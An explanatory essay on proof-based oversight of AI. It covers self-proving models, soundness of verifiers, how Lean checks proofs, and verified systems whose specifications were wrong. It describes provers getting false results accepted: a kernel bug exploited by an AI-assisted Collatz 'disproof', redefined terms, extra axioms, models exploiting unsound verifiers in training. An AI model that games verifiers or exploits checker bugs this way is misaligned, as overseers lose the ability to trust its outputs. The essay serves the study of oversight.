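# Writing the Verifier: What People Must Specify in Proof-Based Oversight of Superhuman AI

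## What does a self-proving model need from people?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people could not do or directly judge themselves. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a training problem. Developers shape a model by marking its outputs as right or wrong, but as tasks get harder, they may no longer be able to do this accurately at a bearable cost. For example, a model might read hundreds of pages of a company's records and answer, law by law, whether the company broke it. An expert could check the answers by reading the same pages, but that is a lot of work for one training example. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a similar example of a long contract in which every passage has to be right. Checking is expensive but possible in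 both cases, whereas if an AI outperforms every expert, there may be nobody who can check its work.

Most methods in the field are still research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Some of these proposals rely on proofs. Finding a proof can take genius or enormous computing power, but checking it mostly takes patience, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

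In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper for people to read (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The code is in Lean, a *proof assistant*. People or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in it, and the software mechanically checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

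They did not need to understand the argument, or to trust Alpöge or Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including Lean's *kernel*, the small core of the software that checks each proof step and that users have to trust. Another item on the communities' list was that Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, its *formal statement*, expresses what mathematicians mean by it. For that, the communities relied instead on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement.

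A self-proving model is meant to provide the same sort of assurance for its ordinary outputs. It gives an answer and then proves to a checking program that the answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea and appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

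### Provers, verifiers and ground truth

Self-proving models are based on interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. An interactive proof is an exchange between a *prover*, which is powerful and untrusted, and a *verifier*. Here the prover is the AI model. The verifier is an efficient program that receives an input and a proposed output, sends the prover queries over a fixed number of rounds, reads the replies, and then accepts or rejects. A written proof, as in Lean, is the simple case in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier sends no queries.

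The verifier has to decide whether an output is correct, which requires a definition of "correct." The *ground truth* provides this definition. It is a function F that assigns to each input x its correct output F(x). (If an input can have several correct outputs, or none, a relation between inputs and outputs replaces the function.) A verifier for F must meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that there is an honest prover that, for every input x, always gets F(x) accepted. *Soundness* requires that, for every input x and every wrong output y, no prover can get y accepted with probability greater than a small number s, called the soundness error.

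The guarantee is appealing for oversight mainly because "no prover at all" includes provers with unlimited computing power and the verifier's full code, so it does not weaken as models become more capable. The error s comes from the verifier's random queries, and repetition shrinks it. A verifier that runs the whole interaction k times with fresh randomness, and accepts only if every run succeeds, has an error of at most s to the power k. The verifier must also use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the prover's computation itself and the proof would be pointless.

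Ordinary accuracy gives no such protection. A language model may score 90% on an algebra benchmark, and a student who asks it one question still has no way of knowing whether this answer belongs to the other 10%. Amit and colleagues therefore define a second quantity alongside accuracy. Let P be the model, V a verifier for F, and μ the distribution from which inputs come. The *verifiability* of P is

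ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y after interacting with P], where x is drawn from μ and y from P(x).

If this probability is at least β, the model is β-self-proving. High verifiability implies high accuracy, and the argument takes one line. Each accepted output is either correct or wrong, and soundness caps the probability of the wrong kind at s:

β ≤ Pr[V accepts and y is correct] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong] ≤ Pr[y is correct] + s.

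So the model is correct with probability at least β − s. For example, if the model has verifiability 0.96 and the verifier has soundness error 0.01, the model answers correctly at least 95% of the time.

A user with one accepted answer needs to know what fraction of accepted answers can be wrong. By the same reasoning, this is at most s/β, which is about 1% in the example. With a poor model whose verifiability is only 0.02, the same verifier would allow up to half of the accepted answers to be wrong, so s has to be small compared with how often the model succeeds.

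The two guarantees also respond differently when the inputs change. Verifiability is an average over μ, so on unfamiliar inputs the model may start failing to prove its answers, and the user may get more rejections. Soundness holds for every input, so the verifier still accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s.

### A verifier for greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues use the example of the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 36 and 84, it is 12. One way to check this is to compute it again with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 84 by 36 leaves 12, and dividing 36 by 12 leaves 0, so the answer is 12. But a verifier that did this would be computing the answer itself, which is the prover's job.

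A shorter check uses a fact known as Bézout's identity. The model sends its answer y together with two integers, which serve as the proof. For 36 and 84 it sends 12 with the coefficients −2 and 1, which anyone can read off the first line of Euclid's algorithm, since 12 = 84 − 2·36. The verifier then checks that

- 12 divides both 36 and 84, and
- 36·(−2) + 84·1 = −72 + 84 = 12.

The verifier accepts if both conditions hold. Checking them takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, no matter how many steps Euclid's algorithm would have needed.

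Both checks are necessary. If the programmer left out the divisibility check, the model could answer 24 with the coefficients −4 and 2, and the verifier would accept it because 36·(−4) + 84·2 = −144 + 168 = 24, although 24 does not divide 36. The model could answer 6 if the sum were not checked, since 6 divides both numbers but is not their greatest common divisor.

Together the checks rule out both errors. Because 12 divides both 36 and 84, it also divides every sum of their multiples. If y is such a sum, it is therefore at least 12. If y also divides both inputs, it is at most 12, their greatest common divisor. This soundness proof, which a person had to supply, works for any pair of positive numbers and involves no chance, so the soundness error is exactly zero.

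The argument holds only if y is positive. In their appendix, Amit and colleagues give only the two checks above as the acceptance rule, and −12 passes both, because it divides 36 and 84, and 36·2 + 84·(−1) = −12. Whether accepting −12 is an error depends on the ground truth. Some branches of algebra count both 12 and −12 as the greatest common divisor, but the schoolbook definition allows only 12, so a verifier for that definition needs a third check, that y is greater than zero. The main text of the paper excludes −12 by taking answers from the numbers 1 to 10,000, but a programmer who worked from the two checks alone could easily miss this, and the model's output format includes a minus sign.

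### How a model learns to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues offer two training methods. *Transcript Learning* starts from records of interactions that ended in acceptance, each with the input, the correct answer, the verifier's queries and an honest prover's replies. The model learns to reproduce the answer and the replies token by token, much as a language model learns to continue text. They prove that each update follows, on average, the gradient of the probability that the model's replies match the honest ones exactly, which is a lower bound on verifiability. Under further assumptions, including a concavity condition that neural networks do not generally meet, they also derive an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and this bound grows with the square of the proof length. Developers can produce the records by running an efficient honest prover, if one exists. If not, they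 can sometimes generate a proof first and then build a problem that it solves, at the risk that the model learns the quirks of the generator instead of the task.

*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no records of honest proofs. The model answers a sampled input and replies to the verifier's queries, and training shifts it toward whatever it produced in the attempts the verifier accepted. A model that never gets anything accepted learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning and continuing with this method. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as an implementation of it. Lambert and colleagues introduced that technique in late 2024, and researchers have since applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. Paradise (2026), who co-wrote the original paper, adds in the lecture *Self-Proving Models* that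 the verifiers in this later work have "rarely been provably sound". The later work therefore trains on the verifier's decisions, mostly without a guarantee that the verifier will reliably reject wrong answers. The consequences depend on how a model learns to exploit a flawed verifier.

The original experiment was small. The team trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen in training.

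| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the model was right almost every time but could prove its answer in only three cases out of five. Since the soundness error here is zero, every accepted answer was correct. Most rejected answers were also correct, because the model had found the divisor but got the coefficients wrong. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning slowly narrowed the gap between correct and proven answers, in a run that took more than a month on a machine with one graphics processor.

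Training the model on examples that showed the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the final coefficients closed most of the gap. The verifier still checked only the coefficients. The model's success rate exceeded the share of number pairs that Euclid's algorithm can finish in that many steps, so it must have proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples showed.

The experiment is fair early evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers as well as give them, and the Riemann proof has since shown AI-assisted proving at a far larger scale. The experiment could not test how hard it is to obtain a verifier, because Bézout's identity already supplied one.

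### What the guarantee takes for granted

Amit and colleagues note that the ground truth F appears only once in their definition of verifiability, in the opening condition that V is a verifier for F. After that, the verifiability score refers only to V. Without its sum check, the divisor program is a complete and sound verifier for the task of finding *some* common divisor. A model that answered 1 to every question would reach 100% verifiability against it, and no one could tell from that score that people had wanted the greatest common divisor.

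The link between V and F has to come from outside the model, and in this theory people supply it. The authors call the verifier "manually-defined" and tailored to one ground truth. They assume that a human has proved its soundness error to be small by analyzing how it works, and that it runs in an environment people can trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also contrasts this kind of verifier with those in neighboring research, which are often trained models themselves.

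A soundness proof requires people to know more about F than training does. Developers can train a model without knowing F in full. Paradise's lecture allows for the case where they have only a sample of inputs with their correct outputs, and a model can learn a good deal from that. A sample isn't enough for a soundness proof, because the proof has to cover every input and every wrong output. Whoever writes it therefore needs a definition that determines which outputs are wrong.

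People already had all of this for greatest common divisors, but they may have none of it for a new task. The definition is ancient and undisputed, apart from the choice of sign. Euclid's algorithm, which Amit and colleagues call possibly the oldest still in use, computes the answer and also produces the coefficients. An existing theorem turns those coefficients into a short proof.

"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" explicitly leaves aside which settings can be verified, and states that its theory applies wherever an interactive proof exists. A theorem that Shamir completed around 1990 shows that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. Paradise's slides describe these problems as "any problem you could dream of solving".

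That gloss is too strong for oversight, because the theorem starts from a problem that somebody has already stated as a computation. Chen and colleagues give this as their main reason why the classical results do not carry over directly to AI safety. Whether a contract is well drafted, for example, depends on human judgment, and nobody has a program for that. They treat the judgment as an oracle, a black box that the verifier may consult a few times, and verify a computation that makes many calls to it. This works under some conditions, for instance when changing a small share of the oracle's answers would not change the result. Someone still has to write down the surrounding computation and decide which questions go to the oracle. Guan and colleagues, who make such protocols faster, class self-proving models separately, among methods for computations that already have interactive proofs.

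People must still specify what counts as correct when approximate answers are allowed. Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to such answers, using the example of counting the primes up to a given number below one billion. People choose a loss function, which measures how far an answer is from the truth, and a threshold for how much error to tolerate. Completeness then applies to answers with no error, and soundness applies to answers whose error exceeds the threshold. Neither guarantee covers the answers in between, so the verifier may accept or reject them. An error of five has a definite meaning for a prime count, but it is much less obvious how to measure the distance between two contracts or two plans for a power grid.

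The paper's current methods require a separate model for each ground truth, which it lists as a limitation. One open problem Paradise lists is building a single model that could prove its answers to a whole class of verifiers. Such a model would save training runs, but each new task in the class would still need a verifier. Proof assistants instead use one kernel to check proofs of any theorem, though people still have to state each theorem.

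Terms from software engineering help distinguish the human tasks. A *specification* is a precise, checkable statement of what an output must satisfy, or a ground truth in written form. *Faithfulness* is agreement between that statement and what people meant by it, and *validation* is checking for that agreement. Soundness relates the verifier to the specification, and a mathematician can prove it, but Amit and colleagues could not have used such a proof to determine whether their users would want −12.

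Stating what counts as correct and building a sound verifier for it takes a few lines for greatest common divisors. For a task that is new, or that only an AI can perform, doing so might be as hard as the task itself, and proofs would then shift the work of oversight without reducing it. Perhaps AI can write much of the specification and verifier, but people would then have to judge specifications they did not write for work they could not do. How well they can do that limits how much oversight can rely on outputs that come with a proof.

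## Which parts of a verifier are written once, and which anew for each task?

The divisor verifier of Amit and colleagues is a few lines long but depends on six layers of decisions. The first is the intention to learn something about two numbers. Second, a definition in ordinary language, "the largest whole number that divides both", settles which answers are correct. Third, a formal statement turns that definition into an exact condition on the answer y. Fourth, proof rules determine what counts as a proof, here two coefficients that pass the checks. Fifth, a checking program applies the rules. Sixth, users make assumptions about the outside world, for instance that the computer multiplies correctly and that nobody mistyped the two numbers.

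Every verifier has these layers, but people can reuse some of them much more than others.

| Layer | Who writes it | How often | What can certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Whoever needs the task done | For each task | Only their own judgment |
| Definition of correctness | Experts in the subject | For each new kind of task | Expert review, worked examples |
| Formal statement | A person or an AI that translates the definition | For each task, with some definitions from a library | Readers who know both the subject and the formal language |
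| Proof rules | Logicians | Once per proof assistant | A mathematical proof, relative to set theory |
| Checking program | Software developers | Once, then updates | Tests, independent versions, a proof about the program |
| Assumptions about the outside world | Engineers and users | Once for the computer, again for whatever the task is about | Measurement and experience |

### One kernel for every theorem

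Verifiers for different tasks share very little. Bézout's identity doesn't help find the shortest route through a road network, so that task would need a new kind of proof, a new checking program and a new soundness proof.

In a proof assistant, people would write only the statement. For the greatest common divisor, it would require that the model's answer y is positive, that y divides both inputs, and that no larger number divides both. The model can prove this by any method. It might well use Bézout's identity, but whoever writes the statement doesn't need to know that identity.

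The convenience comes with some loss of completeness. Euclid's algorithm always produces the coefficients that the divisor verifier requires, but being able to state a problem in Lean doesn't guarantee that any automated search will find a proof, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by stating the soundness of a fast, specialized verifier as a theorem, having a model prove it in Lean once, and then running the fast verifier on every input. If their definition allowed only positive divisors, attempting the proof would also have exposed the missing sign check, because the theorem fails for −12 and so has no proof.

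The kernel therefore moves the human work into the statement and its definitions. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. Proofs used to take most of the effort. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. AI has changed that. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the statement, which Asher (2026) reproduces in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, has four.

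### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proposition as a type, which in programming means a category of objects, and a proof as an object of that type. Freer and Subramanian give the example of the proposition that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is a k such that n = 2k + 1, so a proof pairs k = 1 with a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. The kernel checks that this pair has the type "3 is odd". It would reject a pair with k = 2, since 2·2 + 1 is 5.

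People rarely write these objects by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and build the object, or they leave the work to an AI. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten soundness, because the kernel examines only the finished object. The official kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++.

A proof can also use *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard:

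- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- When mathematicians group objects that they regard as equivalent, equivalent objects land in the same group.
- From any type that has at least one member, a proof may pick a member without saying which.

Anyone can declare further axioms, including the theorem they were supposed to prove, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished. People write the placeholder `sorry` where an argument is missing, and Naskrecki explains in *Introduction to Lean* that Lean stores it as a term of its own, which is why it appears in the list. The list also shows when a proof uses a shortcut that runs a calculation as compiled code, up to 10,000 times faster than in the kernel, because users then have to trust the compiler as well. Rute (2025) wrote on Lean's discussion forum that every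 added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The rules might also be contradictory, in which case Lean could prove anything. Russell found such a contradiction in early set theory in 1901, with the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) starts its discussion of Lean's reliability with this history. Zermelo's axioms for set theory forbid such sets, and type theory, which Lean uses, makes it a syntax error to write them down.

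For readers who trust set theory more, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates the standard set theory, ZFC, into Lean's kind of type theory. Werner also translates a version of the type theory back into ZFC, with added axioms for *inaccessible cardinals*, infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a more exact correspondence, that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. Mathematicians who accept that set theory therefore have no additional reason to doubt Lean's rules for such statements, although the program that applies the rules may still contain mistakes.

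### How Comparator separates the statement from the proof

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends a tool named Comparator for them.

Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes two files. The person who wants the proof writes the Challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover writes the Solution file, which repeats the statement and adds a real proof. Comparator then works through these steps:

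1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they use. Without this step, a prover could keep the wording of a theorem about prime numbers and redefine "prime".
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It runs the whole Solution through the kernel.

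Even so, the result can be trusted only if all the code the Challenge file imports is trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and the kernel is correct. The user also must not have compiled the Solution beforehand, because compiling it runs the prover's code, which could alter the Challenge file.

Comparator is weaker when a challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". The prover can return the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person. This matters for oversight because people often want an AI to produce a design or a plan, not just prove a statement they wrote in advance.

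### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel, both accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the error. When the kernel built an auxiliary type for certain nested data types, it dropped some parameters without checking them. A prover could hide an ill-formed expression in such a parameter and obtain a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows. Lean's front end would normally catch the expression, but a program that generates Lean code can send its output straight to the kernel. According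 to Lean's release note (2026), the exploit worked even under Comparator.

Nanoda had no such gap, but it failed to check a name elsewhere. The disproof combined the two errors by using an expression designed to get past nanoda and hiding it from Lean's kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed their error a week before the report of the Lean bug, and the disproof passed only in the older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suspects both bugs surfaced together because strong models can now find them. According to Lean's previous release note, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

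Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on July 28. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

The episode raised doubts about whether second kernels are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, and says he knows of no independent checker that ever caught a soundness error the main kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, two days later, gives some evidence to the contrary. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone believed, but they show that the second kernel can catch errors in the first. It doesn't catch all of them, since later release notes describe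 another kernel bug for which nanoda also accepted the bogus proof.

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a Lean checker written in Lean, names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the main ways to make a proof assistant more reliable. Lean now uses all three. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. The argument is partly circular because the official kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes the set theory is consistent. The proof still rules out ordinary programming mistakes in con-leche's checking code. To guard against errors in the Lean compiler, Breitner also had an AI translate con-leche into Rust.

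### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Several good kernels are no help if nobody runs them. After OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, nearly half of them with Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One has to ask, first of all, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions. The other three concern the code:

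- **Does it compile?** Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and there it did.
- **Does it prove the theorem as stated?** The list of axioms exposes gaps and extra assumptions, and Comparator exposes altered definitions.
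- **Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?** Other kernels can check this, if they are up to date.

Buzzard had no reason to expect failures among OpenAI's papers, but many had not yet gone through all the tests. De Moura says that the current method of rechecking proofs with external kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some Lean users propose. Buzzard's experience also shows that an outside checker may depend on hardware from the company whose proof it is checking.

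Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind a website that AI agents write. Six kernels accepted all the files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and eight theorems were now listed as using an axiom that the site had said they avoided. AI agents compared the site's claims with the files and found thirteen that the proofs did not fully support.

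### Why kernel errors are easier to repair

People can recognize a kernel bug without knowing the mathematics being checked, because any proof of "false" reveals an error. Every Lean user benefits from the search for such bugs, and AI has made searching easier. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, users can rerun it on old proofs without rereading any theorems. The same applies to the software around the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits exploited a faulty text-handling function to make Lean display its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof, and one patch removed the flaw for everyone.

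Until somebody finds a bug in a shared kernel, a prover able to exploit it can get false answers accepted on every task that uses the kernel. This is a strong reason to use several kernels and to recheck old proofs after each repair.

Running more kernels doesn't catch a wrong statement, because its proof may be valid, and then every kernel will correctly accept it. Somebody who knows the subject and what people wanted to prove has to notice that the theorem is the wrong one. Shared definitions help somewhat, since correcting a definition in Mathlib benefits every later statement that uses it. But a new kind of task often needs definitions that no library contains, and correcting one task's statement usually doesn't help with the next. On the Artificial Wasteland site, one command ran the kernels over all 26 files, but the agents had to reread each of the thirteen overstated claims against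 its own file, and twenty more discrepancies still needed correction.

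## What goes wrong when software is proved against the wrong specification?

A sound kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but even a simple program's specification is easy to get wrong. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the obvious requirement is that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The usual repair is to add that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as before. That condition wouldn't be enough by itself, since a program could return the input unchanged. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list, such as 1, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

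The original specification was *too weak*. Its author wanted a sorted list and wrote down a condition that other outputs also meet.

A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning no output can violate it. Suppose the author wants to compare the numbers at positions i and j whenever i comes before j, but mistakenly writes a condition that applies only when i comes before j and j comes before i. No such positions exist, so every output passes.

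Or the specification may match what its author had in mind but *omit a property* that users need. If a shop sorts its customers by age, the two conditions don't determine the order of customers who are the same age, so a list that used to be alphabetical within each age may come out shuffled. Many sorting programs leave ties in their original order, and people can come to rely on this without asking for it.

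Finally, a specification may rest on a *false model of the surroundings*. The proof might assume that nothing else changes the list while the program sorts it. If another program does, the result can be out of order even though every step of the proof is valid.

Trying to prove a program correct exposes some mistakes. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that wrong assumptions show up as proof steps that nobody can complete. This works when a specification requires something false, as with the divisor verifier that lacked a sign check. But all four faults above make the prover's job easier, so the proof succeeds and looks normal. A weak condition takes less work to prove, a vacuous one takes almost none, an omitted property needs no proof at all, and a false assumption lets the prover rely on something untrue.

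### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The best evidence on how often this happens is now almost a decade old. It concerns distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when some of them crash or messages get lost. These systems are hard to get right, and by 2017 researchers had built a few with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three of them, all research prototypes with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

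| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Proved protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, links the proved program to the operating system and the network. The proofs rely on assumptions about how this layer behaves, and all eleven bugs in it came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithms, for example, relied on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one, and a user might then see the reply to a request but not the request. Verdi's developers assumed that a record on disk is always complete, but a crash during a write could leave a partial record, and the server would then crash each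 time it tried to recover.

One Verdi bug was in code generated from a proved function. The function built a list of the entries a lagging server had missed. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't take into account.

Chapar also contained a vacuous check. In one of its test programs, a user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program had just established that the post said "Uploaded". The fix was to replace `post` with `photo`.

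IronFleet's specification didn't require its server to recognize duplicate requests. When a server's confirmation gets lost, the user's computer sends the request again, and a server that doesn't recognize the duplicate may carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's server did recognize duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a server keeping a simple count to end up at any number after a single operation.

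IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and they didn't think *linearizability*, the consistency guarantee they had proved, required the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this. So even experts who agreed on the name of a property disagreed about what it required, and the proof couldn't settle the matter. The developers added a comment to the code to warn users.

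The three remaining bugs were in the verification tools, though not in the parts that reason about proofs. In IronFleet, a tool that read the verifier's output stopped at the line reporting no errors and missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed this way, any program passed, even one that asserted "false".

### The Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

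Specifications can also fail where two proved components meet. In 2017 the WPA2 protocol protected practically all secured Wi-Fi networks. A device joining such a network first goes through a *handshake*, an exchange of four messages that produces a secret key. The device then installs the key and uses it to encrypt its traffic. A 2005 proof by He and colleagues had shown that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. The encryption also uses numbers supplied by a counter, and other researchers had proved that it is secure as long as it never uses the same number twice with the same key.

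In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the KRACK attack, which allowed someone within radio range to read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to protect. WPA2's handshake and its encryption had each been proved secure, and neither proof was wrong. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the 2005 handshake proof as apparently correct, and the key did stay secret. But the proof's model of the handshake ended before the device installed the key. The standard allowed a device to install the same key more than once, and each installation reset the encryption's counter to zero. The encryption then reused old counter values with the same key, which its own security proof had assumed would never happen.

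The two proofs therefore had different faults. The handshake's specification omitted the property that a device installs each key only once. The encryption proof made a false assumption about its surroundings, that a counter never restarts. Either group could have noticed this, but according to Cryptography Engineering, apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts together. The post also blames the standards body, whose documents were hard for outside researchers to obtain and contained no formal description of the handshake's states.

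Manufacturers could fix the problem by making sure that devices install a key only once. Proving that the fix was sufficient took longer. Fifteen years after the original proof, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) gave the first formal argument that the patched protocol, which was in use worldwide, meets its security claims. Its model covered the handshake, the encryption and several other mechanisms together, and was the first detailed enough to reveal KRACK.

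### What the lean-zip theorem covers

In early 2026, AI took over most of the work that had made such proofs rare. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude translate zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. According to de Moura, Claude needed little guidance and had no special training in theorem proving. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran the library's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same way as the first, was still in progress in February.

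The main theorem of *lean-zip*, as the result is known, concerns any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level. It states that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Claude chose the size limit itself because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura regards the limit as a side effect of how the AI worked, one that a human engineer would probably have removed. In a June talk, Lean (2026) presents a later version of the theorem in which the user sets the maximum output size, and describes Claude as having "proved the code correct".

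The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but on its own it is a weak specification of a compression library. It would hold even if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or to follow the zlib format so that other software can open it. It also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas people mostly decompress files from somebody else, which may be damaged or malicious. Claude's version does much more than the theorem requires, and there are further theorems about the compression method and the checksums. But anyone who wants to know whether lean-zip can replace zlib has to look at those theorems and the tests too.

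In April, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reported on a search for errors in lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI doing the search wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then set up 16 programs that fed the library altered and malformed files for about 19 hours, more than 105 million times in all. They found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but they did expose two faults that the proofs didn't cover:

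- The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part.
- Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, could reserve too little memory for a very large request and then write past the end of it. This error was in every version of Lean up to then. Lean released a fix on April 14.

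The runtime error did not affect the theorem, because the theorem is about the Lean functions as mathematical objects. But users run compiled code, and the theorem applies to that code only if the compiler and the runtime behave as expected.

Commenters on Hacker News objected to the blog post's title, arguing that nobody had found a bug in anything Lean had proved and that fixing the runtime and the archive code would leave the theorem unchanged. The blogger answered that people who lose money through such an error won't be consoled by knowing which layer it was in. The commenters are right about the theorem, but an error in any layer can likewise harm someone who relies on an AI's output.

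### Where the remaining errors gather

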